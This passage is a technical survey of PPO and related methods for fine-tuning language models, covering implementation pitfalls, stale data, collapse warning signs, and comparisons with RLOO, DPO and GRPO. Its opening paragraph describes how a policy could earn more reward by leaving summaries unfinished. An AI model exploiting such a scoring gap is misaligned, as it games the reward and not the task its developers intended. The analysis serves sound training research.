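The end-of-text token also affects scoring. The reward model is trained only on its output at that token, so its outputs elsewhere are meaningless. If a summary reaches the length limit unfinished, the code may use one of those outputs as the score. Huang and colleagues gave every unfinished summary a fixed score of −1, which they believe OpenAI did too. This discourages unfinished summaries only if finished ones usually score higher. The largest reward model gave two finished summaries from their smallest supervised model scores of −3.4 and −4.0. If such scores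 were typical, the model would score higher by leaving a summary unfinished.

They turned dropout off, as Ziegler's team had, because dropout would move the ratio away from 1 before the policy had changed and make the KL estimate unreliable.

The sampling temperature can cause a related error. Suppose the policy gives one of two tokens a probability of 1%. At a temperature of 0.7, which Huang and colleagues used, the sampler picks it only 0.14% of the time. If the training code computes probabilities without adjusting for temperature, it updates a different policy from the one that generated the text. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), an earlier reproduction of Ziegler's style experiments, reports an informal test in which leaving out the adjustment made the KL divergence rise faster and performance worsen.

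The two reproductions also start the critic differently, each following the OpenAI code it was based on. One sets the weights of the critic's output layer to zero, so its first estimates are all zero, and the other copies the reward model. Copying the reward model was disastrous for long reasoning, but these summaries have at most 53 tokens, so with λ = 0.95 the final reward still has a weight of about 7% at the first token. Neither reproduction compares the two methods.

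### A constant in the optimiser

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, and adds a small constant ε to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them for being too small early on. PyTorch adds ε after this correction and TensorFlow adds it before, which gives different steps:

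PyTorch: step = η · m̂ / ( √v̂ + ε )

TensorFlow: step = η · m̂ / ( √v̂ + ε / √(1 − β₂ᵗ) )

Here η is the learning rate, m̂ and v̂ are the corrected averages, t is the number of steps so far, and β₂ is usually 0.999. At the first step, TensorFlow's added constant is about 32 times larger than PyTorch's. If a gradient is the same size as ε, PyTorch's first step is about 16 times larger. The difference mostly disappears over roughly the first thousand steps.

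Ziegler's team had used TensorFlow. Hugging Face took the prompts, responses and rewards from the original code and compared the optimisers on identical data at the start of training:

| Measurement | TensorFlow | PyTorch | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
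| Approximate KL divergence | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

This is good evidence that the constant changes the early updates, but its effect on the final model is less certain. The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version of the optimiser, but GPT-2 XL had larger jumps in KL divergence with PyTorch's version, up to 17.5 in one run. Larger models may have smaller gradients for each weight, which would make the constant matter more.

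### Batch size and repeated passes

The number of updates before new data arrive is the number of passes over the batch times the number of minibatches in it. Extra passes use each response in more updates. With extra minibatches, each response is still used only once per pass, but the system can generate text in larger blocks and switch less often between generating and training. Increasing either number makes the data staler. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the trade-off for repeated passes the "K-epoch dilemma", where K is the number of passes.

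*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) tests the effect of stale data on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Average accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested when updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. Every run had 1,600 gradient steps, so more updates per batch did not mean more training.

The damage may take time to appear. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) describes PPO runs with four updates per batch in which an agent's success rate was competitive at first and then fell sharply. The share of clipped tokens and the KL divergence rose at the same time.

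*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and no critic. The first runs used batches of 512 prompts and minibatches of 32, giving 16 updates per batch. Responses became shorter and test scores fell. Setting both sizes to 64 gave one update per batch, and training was stable. However, the minibatch size also doubled, so staleness may not explain the whole difference.

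PPO can become unstable when batches are too small or too large. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) searched for stable PPO settings for a 3-billion-parameter model. Two passes over batches of 512 worked best, while training was unstable with batches of 128 and 2,048. Small batches give noisy gradients. The instability with large batches is harder to explain, but if the minibatch size stayed the same, a larger batch also meant more updates on stale data.

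Very stale data can still be useful. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 updates per batch instead of the usual four or so. Clipping to the standard range of 0.8 to 1.2 removed much of the learning signal, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, a 7-billion-parameter model learned quickly but then collapsed.

Before the collapse, the average ratio of tokens with negative advantages fell sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to 1. Ignoring the tokens whose ratios had fallen below 0.0001 did not prevent the collapse, but ignoring the tokens that came after them did. Once the policy has made a piece of text extremely unlikely, it almost never reaches the words that follow. But those words can still have ordinary ratios, so training keeps applying large updates to them.

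Tian and colleagues therefore drop any response with a negative advantage that contains such a token. Across five models, this made training 1.53 times faster on average, and accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary GRPO on four of them.

### How repeated passes can degrade a network

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, found another problem with repeated passes in experiments on Atari games and simulated robots. They counted how many independent directions were needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features of the policy network's last hidden layer. This number, called the feature rank, fell during training in five of six games and seven of eight robot set-ups, and it fell sooner with more passes over each batch.

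In half of the games and three of the four robot tasks, performance eventually collapsed. Fewer passes delayed the collapse but did not prevent it if training lasted long enough. Nearly all the units in the layer had stopped responding to their input, so the policy gave the same, almost uniform probabilities in every state. Its entropy was therefore high, unlike in entropy collapse. The networks had also become worse at learning new targets, which helps explain why they did not recover.

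Clipping couldn't stop this, because it relies on an update for one state having little effect on other states. Suppose only one feature still works, and it is twice as strong in state Y as in state X. The policy initially gives a good action a 50% probability in both states. With ε = 0.2, updates from Y stop when its probability reaches 60%, but X has then reached only 55%. Updates from X continue until it also reaches 60%, by which time Y is at 69% and its ratio is 1.38, above the limit of 1.2.

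Moalla and colleagues tried three remedies:

- A penalty on changes in the features since the batch was collected gave the most consistent improvement. It prevented performance collapse in two games.
- Sharing a network between the policy and critic helped when rewards were frequent but did harm when they were rare. Hiding 90% of the rewards in one game reversed the benefit there.
- Resetting Adam's averages after each batch, or making them forget faster, improved the features but did not prevent collapse.

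These networks were small and had no normalisation layers. Language models have such layers and start from pretrained weights, so they may be less vulnerable. The result for rare rewards is at least consistent with Stiennon and colleagues' decision to separate the policy from the critic.

### Numerical failures in very small models

Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on three kinds of text. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, BF16 arithmetic could produce probability ratios above a million within the first few updates. Using 32-bit numbers throughout PPO solved the problem.

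They blame the rounding of two similar log-probabilities before subtraction, but this can't explain such large ratios by itself. BF16 rounds a log-probability near −10 by at most 0.03, so rounding both changes the ratio by at most about 6%. A ratio of a million requires the log-probabilities to differ by nearly 14. Either larger errors arose earlier in the calculation, or the policy actually changed. Their ratio also includes any earlier drift, because it compares the policy with the supervised model instead of the policy that wrote the text.

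Another failure produced no error message. The team used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Some versions of the software froze the added matrices too. The policy generated text and the code computed a loss, but the policy's weights did not change. Merging the old matrices into the model and adding new ones restored training.

The full set of fixes also included skipping minibatches with an average ratio above 5, clipping the whitened rewards, and restoring the previous weights after a numerical error. All 15 combinations of model and text finished training, but only three showed a statistically significant gain in reward and one got significantly worse, so finishing a run does not show that the model improved. The 70-million-parameter model did not improve for any of the texts.

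### Warning signs

Lin and colleagues describe a typical collapse. The model suddenly refuses to answer or writes incomplete sentences, the average response gets shorter, and the reward drops. The critic's loss rose sharply before or during these failures, which makes it a useful warning sign. The rise doesn't prove that the critic caused the collapse, because a policy that changes quickly also makes the critic's old estimates wrong. Raising, lowering and varying the critic's learning rate brought no significant improvement.

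They had more success when they returned to a model saved three iterations before the failure, reset the critic, and trained it for one iteration before updating the policy again. Training still collapsed 10 to 20 iterations later, but the model reached a much higher reward first.

A run can fail even while its reward rises. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a guide for users of the TRL library, says the total reward should keep increasing if training works. Two of Huang's runs with 1-billion-parameter models met this criterion, and they earned more total reward than the other runs even after the drift penalty. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85. But their summaries ran words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human references less than 20% of the time.

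The average probability ratio should stay near 1. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives 2, 1,000 and 0.1 as examples of values that signal trouble. A single ratio of 1,000 among 100,000 tokens raises the average by only 0.01, so the largest and smallest ratios are worth recording too.

The same symptom can have several causes, and the remedies in this table have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

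| Symptom | First check | Reported remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios differ from 1 before the first update | Dropout and sampling temperature | Turn dropout off and use the same temperature in training | Experience of Huang and colleagues and an informal test by Hugging Face |
| Ratios or KL divergence jump in the first updates | The optimiser's ε | Use TensorFlow's formula | Controlled test by Hugging Face, mainly of early updates |
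| Ratios reach thousands or millions | Number format | Use 32-bit numbers | Experience of Haque and colleagues, whose test changed several things at once |
| Reward and KL divergence never move | Whether any weights change | Merge the LoRA matrices and add new ones | Experience of Haque and colleagues |
| Responses don't end | Padding token | Use a separate padding token and a fixed low score | Experience of Huang and colleagues |
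| Responses shorten as soon as training begins | The critic's starting weights | Pretrain the critic | Controlled ablation by Yue and colleagues |
| Responses shorten later and accuracy falls | Updates per batch | Make fewer updates per batch | Controlled for accuracy in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, but not for length |
| Ratios of tokens with negative advantages fall towards zero | Age of the data | Drop the affected responses | Controlled ablation by Tian and colleagues |
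| Broken sentences, with a rise in critic loss | Samples from recent iterations | Restart from an earlier model with a new critic | Experience of Lin and colleagues, and only a temporary fix |
| KL divergence climbs while the reward rises | Samples and the drift penalty | Raise β | Controlled comparison by Fu and colleagues |
| High entropy, with the same probabilities in every state | Inactive units and feature rank | Penalise changes in the features | Controlled tests by Moalla and colleagues, on small control networks only |

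A single run is weak evidence for or against any of these settings. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, one run failed despite using FP16, after a brief spike in the difference between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training programs. A second run with the same settings finished normally.

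## Is the full PPO algorithm worth its cost?

Much of the work of keeping PPO stable goes into its critic, its clipping and their settings. A developer can also remove these parts and see what gets worse. Two teams argued for this in 2024, when critic-based PPO was still the standard way to train language models on human preferences.

### Taking PPO apart

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that PPO's safeguards suit a policy that starts from random weights. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so they expected its gradients to be less noisy and destructive updates to be rare. They therefore argued that using a critic to reduce noise was not worth the bias it adds.

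They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using Anthropic's dialogue data. The reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, which gave the critic's estimates more influence. They then turned off clipping for both the policy and the critic, and finally removed the probability ratio. Training went just as well and, if anything, slightly better without clipping. In their ordinary PPO runs, clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average, whatever the model and dataset.

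That low share doesn't prove clipping is unnecessary, because in the later experiments on Divergence PPO, at most 0.5% of the updates seemed to cause a collapse. The runs without clipping are better evidence that it is unnecessary, but they used short responses and nearly on-policy data. Limits on the update matter more when developers reuse a batch many times or train on outdated samples.

With λ = 1 and no clipping or ratio, PPO becomes a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues also tested two methods without a critic. One was REINFORCE with the average of all past rewards as its baseline. The other, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples k responses to each prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

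gradient = (1/k) Σᵢ ( Rᵢ − average of the other k − 1 rewards ) · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

If one of four responses earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful response gets an advantage of +1 and each of the others gets −0.33. GRPO's advantages for this group are in the same ratio.

REINFORCE and RLOO can be described as treating a whole response, rather than each token, as one action. With one reward at the end, this distinction doesn't change the average update, and the methods differ mainly in how much noise their baselines remove.

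GPT-4 judged the results against the reference responses in each dataset. The last column gives the average length of the Llama model's dialogue responses, in tokens.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
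| Plain policy gradient with a critic | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |

PPO came last in every column, but its largest loss looks like a run that went wrong, because the model answered in 16 tokens and may have lost simply by saying too little. On summaries, PPO was only about three points behind REINFORCE. Huang and colleagues reached a win rate of nearly 80% with PPO on the same task, using a Pythia model of the same size. They used a different judge, but their result suggests that a better implementation could have come close to RLOO.

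Even if REINFORCE only matches PPO, it is the better choice, because it needs one fewer large model and has fewer settings. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument, pointing out that PPO doesn't use three properties of language-model fine-tuning: responses are quick to generate, adding a token has a predictable effect on the state, and the reward applies to the whole response. Its method is a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the reward for the response the policy writes when it always picks the most likely token.

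### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, does without reinforcement learning altogether. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives r = β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the policy can serve as its own reward model. Training makes this implied reward predict people's choices:

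L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Here y_w is the response that people preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of y_w and halved that of y_l. The implied chance that a person prefers y_w is then 53%, so minimising the loss still moves the two probabilities further apart. DPO needs no sampling, separate reward model or critic, and it runs much like supervised fine-tuning.

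By early 2024, DPO had produced many of the best results on academic benchmarks, but Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that it can favour responses that nobody has judged. Suppose the reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and in the only comparison, A is preferred to B. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimises DPO's loss, because it never writes B. PPO's best policy would give C a probability of zero, because it multiplies each response's reference probability by some factor and C's reference probability is zero.

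The example depends on C having zero probability, but a real language model gives every response some probability. If C had even a tiny probability, a reward model could fit the one comparison perfectly and still give C a very high score, which would lead PPO to the same bad policy. PPO's practical advantage is that it samples responses outside the comparison data, so the KL penalty can act on them. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

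Xu and colleagues also looked for the settings PPO needs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on dialogue and a 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama model on programming problems, where test cases supplied the reward. Each row of this table after the second adds one change. The APPS columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContests column gives the share solved within 1,000.

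| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

The changes hardly mattered on dialogue. On code, the first version of PPO made the supervised model much worse, while the last version clearly improved it. Anyone who had tested only the first version would have concluded that PPO doesn't work for programming. This is a reason to be cautious about any comparison in which PPO does badly.

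With these settings, PPO beat DPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's dialogue responses 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. On CodeContests, with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts, PPO solved 22.4% of the problems and the supervised model solved 15.2%. The DPO model wrote meaningless code and solved none. PPO's gains on APPS depended on model size, and with 7 billion parameters it did slightly worse than supervised training.

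Much of DPO's weakness came from training on a fixed dataset. On a safety dataset, 55.4% of the DPO model's responses were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Repeatedly sampling new responses from the model, labelling them with a reward model and running DPO again raised the share to 99.9%, although the responses were less helpful than PPO's. This supports training on the model's own outputs, which REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO also do, but the study tested none of those methods.

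In the tests by Ahmadian and colleagues, DPO beat PPO on dialogue with both models, and RLOO with four samples beat DPO. The two studies therefore disagree about DPO and PPO, and neither shows that a well-tuned PPO is better than a well-tuned REINFORCE. Both studies are also out of date as guides to current training, because they used models from 2023 and came before long chains of reasoning became common.

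### Why GRPO displaced the critic

GRPO spread after DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-R1, a widely copied reasoning model. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since then, citing memory use, simplicity and unreliable value estimates.

Removing the critic saves a lot of memory because the critic is trained alongside the policy. With the Adam optimiser and a common mix of number formats, each weight in training takes about 16 bytes, compared with 2 for a frozen weight. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, the policy and critic take about 112 gigabytes each, while the frozen reference and reward models take 14 each. Without the critic, the total falls from 252 to 140 gigabytes, not counting the working memory needed to process text.

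Measured savings are smaller but still considerable. In *SAPO*, Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built the critic into the policy network, so one model both writes text and estimates values. On two agent benchmarks, their method used 15 to 36% less peak memory and took about 23% less time per iteration than PPO with a separate critic, with a similar success rate.

GRPO is also simpler to set up. A group average has no starting weights, learning rate or λ to get wrong, and it adjusts to each new policy because it is computed from the current responses.

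The complaint about value estimates has some experimental support too. *Hista and Numca* (2026) compares a PPO critic's estimates with the average reward of a group of responses. On problems the critic had not trained on, its estimates shrank towards the group average and gave no guidance about individual steps. PPO estimated values slightly better than GRPO, but only after the first pass through the data. A critic like this uses memory to produce roughly the same estimates that GRPO gets by averaging.

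GRPO kept PPO's per-token ratio, clipped objective and option of several updates per batch, along with the drift penalty. It dropped the value function, its training loss and generalised advantage estimation.

### Is GRPO a kind of PPO?

Researchers disagree about whether to call group-relative methods PPO. Liang and colleagues describe them as variants of PPO without a critic. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls PPO and GRPO two extremes of one method that differ only in their baseline. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the two as separate algorithms, and Wei and colleagues use "PPO" only when there is a critic.

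Whether PPO is still the default depends on whether the name means the clipped update or the full 2017 algorithm. Most open work on reinforcement learning for language models still uses the clipped update or something close to it, but the full algorithm stopped being the default when developers copied DeepSeek-R1. The survey finds that methods without a critic dominate current practice, and that nearly all methods assign credit from the final reward rather than from learned estimates.

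### More than 1,200 runs

Researchers began using critics again in 2025 and 2026, in work such as VAPO and SAO. But VAPO used batches of 512 responses and SAO used batches of 128, and a comparison at one batch size may not hold at another. Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, therefore varied the batch size, the influence of the critic and the difficulty of the task together. Their November 2026 study covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

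The simplest tasks were Pendulum, in which the policy swings a pole upright, and the half cheetah, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions. The researchers moved all the reward to the end of each episode, as is usual for text. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and Qwen3.5-4B on tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

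To isolate the effect of the advantages, the study used the same policy objective for every method. This objective replaced PPO's clipping with a rule that excluded any token whose probability ratio fell outside the range 0.5 to 5, whatever its advantage. In this study, "PPO" therefore means that the advantages came from a critic, and "GRPO" means that they came from a group. The critics for the language models were pretrained, learned from observed rewards and received information that the policy did not, such as the reference answer.

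PPO used the length-adaptive λ with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, where a lower α gives the critic's later estimates more influence. The table shows average test accuracy for mathematics and average test reward for the terminal tasks, both in per cent.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
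| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The critic helped when batches were small. With large batches, GRPO caught up with the versions of PPO that relied lightly on the critic's later estimates and overtook the version that relied on them heavily. In the language-model tests with large batches, GRPO tied with PPO when α was 0.5 or 1.5.

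On the control tasks, PPO led at the smallest batch size in every setting except Pendulum with five actions. At the largest batch size, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO needed larger batches to take the lead when episodes were longer. In Pendulum with α = 0.1, it took a lasting lead from a batch size of 4 when episodes had five actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200. In the half cheetah with 200 actions, PPO with a higher α was still ahead at 65,536.

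### Calculating the crossover

A larger batch reduces the noise in a gradient estimate but not its bias. Wei and colleagues expressed this in a formula for how closely the direction of a batch's gradient matches that of the true gradient.

They give each method an alignment c, the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true gradient, so that c = 1 means exactly the right direction. They also give it a noise scale ν, the variance from a single response divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine is roughly:

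cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

When B is much smaller than ν, noise dominates. As B grows, the cosine approaches c and can't rise above it. Setting the values for PPO and GRPO equal gives the batch size at which GRPO takes the lead:

B* = ( c_PPO² ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² ν_PPO ) / ( c_GRPO² − c_PPO² )

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. A critic with a lot of influence lowers the noise scale to 200 but also lowers the alignment to 0.8:

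B* = (0.64 × 1,000 − 1 × 200) / (1 − 0.64) = 440 / 0.36 ≈ 1,222

Giving the critic less influence might produce an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 400, which would move the crossover to about 5,154. The next table gives the expected cosines.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance on critic | PPO, light reliance on critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 1,222 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
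| 5,154 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

If a harder task made both noise scales five times larger, both crossovers would occur at batches five times larger. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, an upper bound on the noise scale grows in proportion to the number of actions. On the half-cheetah task, GRPO's measured noise scale rose from 144 with five actions to 4,032 with 200.

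On the control tasks, where the cosine formula could be checked, it predicted the cosines well. With c and ν estimated from very large batches, its typical error at smaller batch sizes was 0.003 for the half cheetah and 0.015 for Pendulum. But a critic doesn't always provide the trade-off that the crossover formula assumes. In the half cheetah, PPO's noise scale was lower than GRPO's in only 66 of 90 comparisons.

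On the control tasks, using the critic only as a baseline (λ = 1) gave almost the same scores as α = 1.5, so most of the critic's benefit on these tasks seems to come from reducing noise rather than from using its later estimates to judge individual steps.

### Compute costs and the study's limits

PPO can require less computation than GRPO, even though it trains a second model, because it needs fewer responses to reach a given score. On the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 and α = 0.5 scored 33.8 after an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed batches of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. These figures leave out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Even with all of that pretraining added to this one run, PPO would have used well under half as many GPU-hours as GRPO. With batches of 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO while using 18 to 29% less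 computation.

The terminal results come from one training run per setting. Their error bars reflect repeated tests of the finished model, so they don't show how much the results would differ in a second training run. The language models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the team used only one starting model for each kind of task. The team also kept the policy's learning rate the same at every batch size, although large batches can often support a higher one.

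Group size may also affect the terminal comparison. In each batch of 128 attempts, PPO trained on 128 different tasks, while GRPO trained on only eight, with 16 attempts at each. The researchers found that changing the group size would have made little difference to the gradient on mathematics and the control tasks, but they did not check this on the terminal tasks.

The hidden information given to the critics probably matters less. On mathematics, critics without it led to almost the same accuracy.

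### Agents and short answers

Other comparisons from 2026 also suggest that critics help more with agents than with short answers. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese retailer JD.com compared GRPO with a simplified version of SAO that had no critic pretraining. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on three years of AIME problems. On single-turn mathematics, GRPO led by 11.1 points after 200 steps and 1.7 after 500. When the model could use a Python interpreter over several turns, GRPO led by 6.0 points after 100 steps, but the critic-based method led by 1.4 after 500. That final lead is small, and the method trailed early on because its critic started untrained.

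They also give a practical reason for avoiding groups in agent training. GRPO can't compute an advantage until every attempt in a group is finished, so when some take much longer than others, the early ones become outdated while they wait. A critic can evaluate each attempt as soon as it finishes.

Pan and colleagues suggest letting the critic's accuracy decide when to use it. With λ = 1 and a single final reward, they show that:

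explained variance = ( P_B − P_A ) / ( P_B + R )

P_A is the variance of the critic's errors, P_B is how much the true values vary between states, and R is the randomness that no critic could predict. If P_A is 0.02, P_B is 0.05 and R is 0.15, the explained variance is +0.15, so the critic removes more noise than it adds. If P_A rises to 0.08, the explained variance is −0.15 and a simple average does better. The EVPO method makes this check for each batch and uses the critic or the average as the baseline, whichever should be less noisy.

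| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

PPO scored far higher than GRPO on the two grid puzzles and the simulated shopping task, and about the same on mathematics. EVPO scored higher than both on every task. Each score is the best reached at any point in training, on only 32 test problems with 16 attempts each, so it may be partly luck. The models had 3 or 7 billion parameters.

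### What developers use in late 2026

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the clearest example of a large open model returning to a critic. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI news report, says that earlier GLM models used GRPO. The new model's tasks ran so long that the team split each attempt into pieces, which were hard to average within a group. The team switched to PPO, whose critic can evaluate each attempt separately. SemiAnalysis lists SAO among the techniques behind both GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3.

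SAO has PPO's critic but not its clipped objective, the reverse of GRPO. Whether Z.ai went back to PPO or moved further away therefore depends on whether the critic or the clipped objective defines PPO.

The terminal agent *T1* (2026) is closer to the original algorithm. It uses PPO with a clipping range of 0.2 and a separate critic as large as the policy. The critic trains for a full pass over the data before the policy starts to learn, and λ is 1.

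The published evidence on other Chinese developers is older and suggests that they use methods without a critic. DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO, and the Qwen team's GSPO, from 2025, also compares responses within a group. DeepSeek-V4 and the latest Qwen models may have been trained differently, since a developer can change its algorithm between releases, as Z.ai did. Moonshot trains Kimi without a reference model but could still use a critic, because the two networks serve different purposes.

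The detailed evidence that closed laboratories used PPO dates from 2022, when OpenAI described using it for InstructGPT and Anthropic for its early assistants. Xu and colleagues stated in 2024 that PPO had produced both ChatGPT and Claude, but they worked at neither company, and their reference for Claude was the chatbot's web address. None of this shows which algorithm OpenAI and Anthropic use for the models they sell now.
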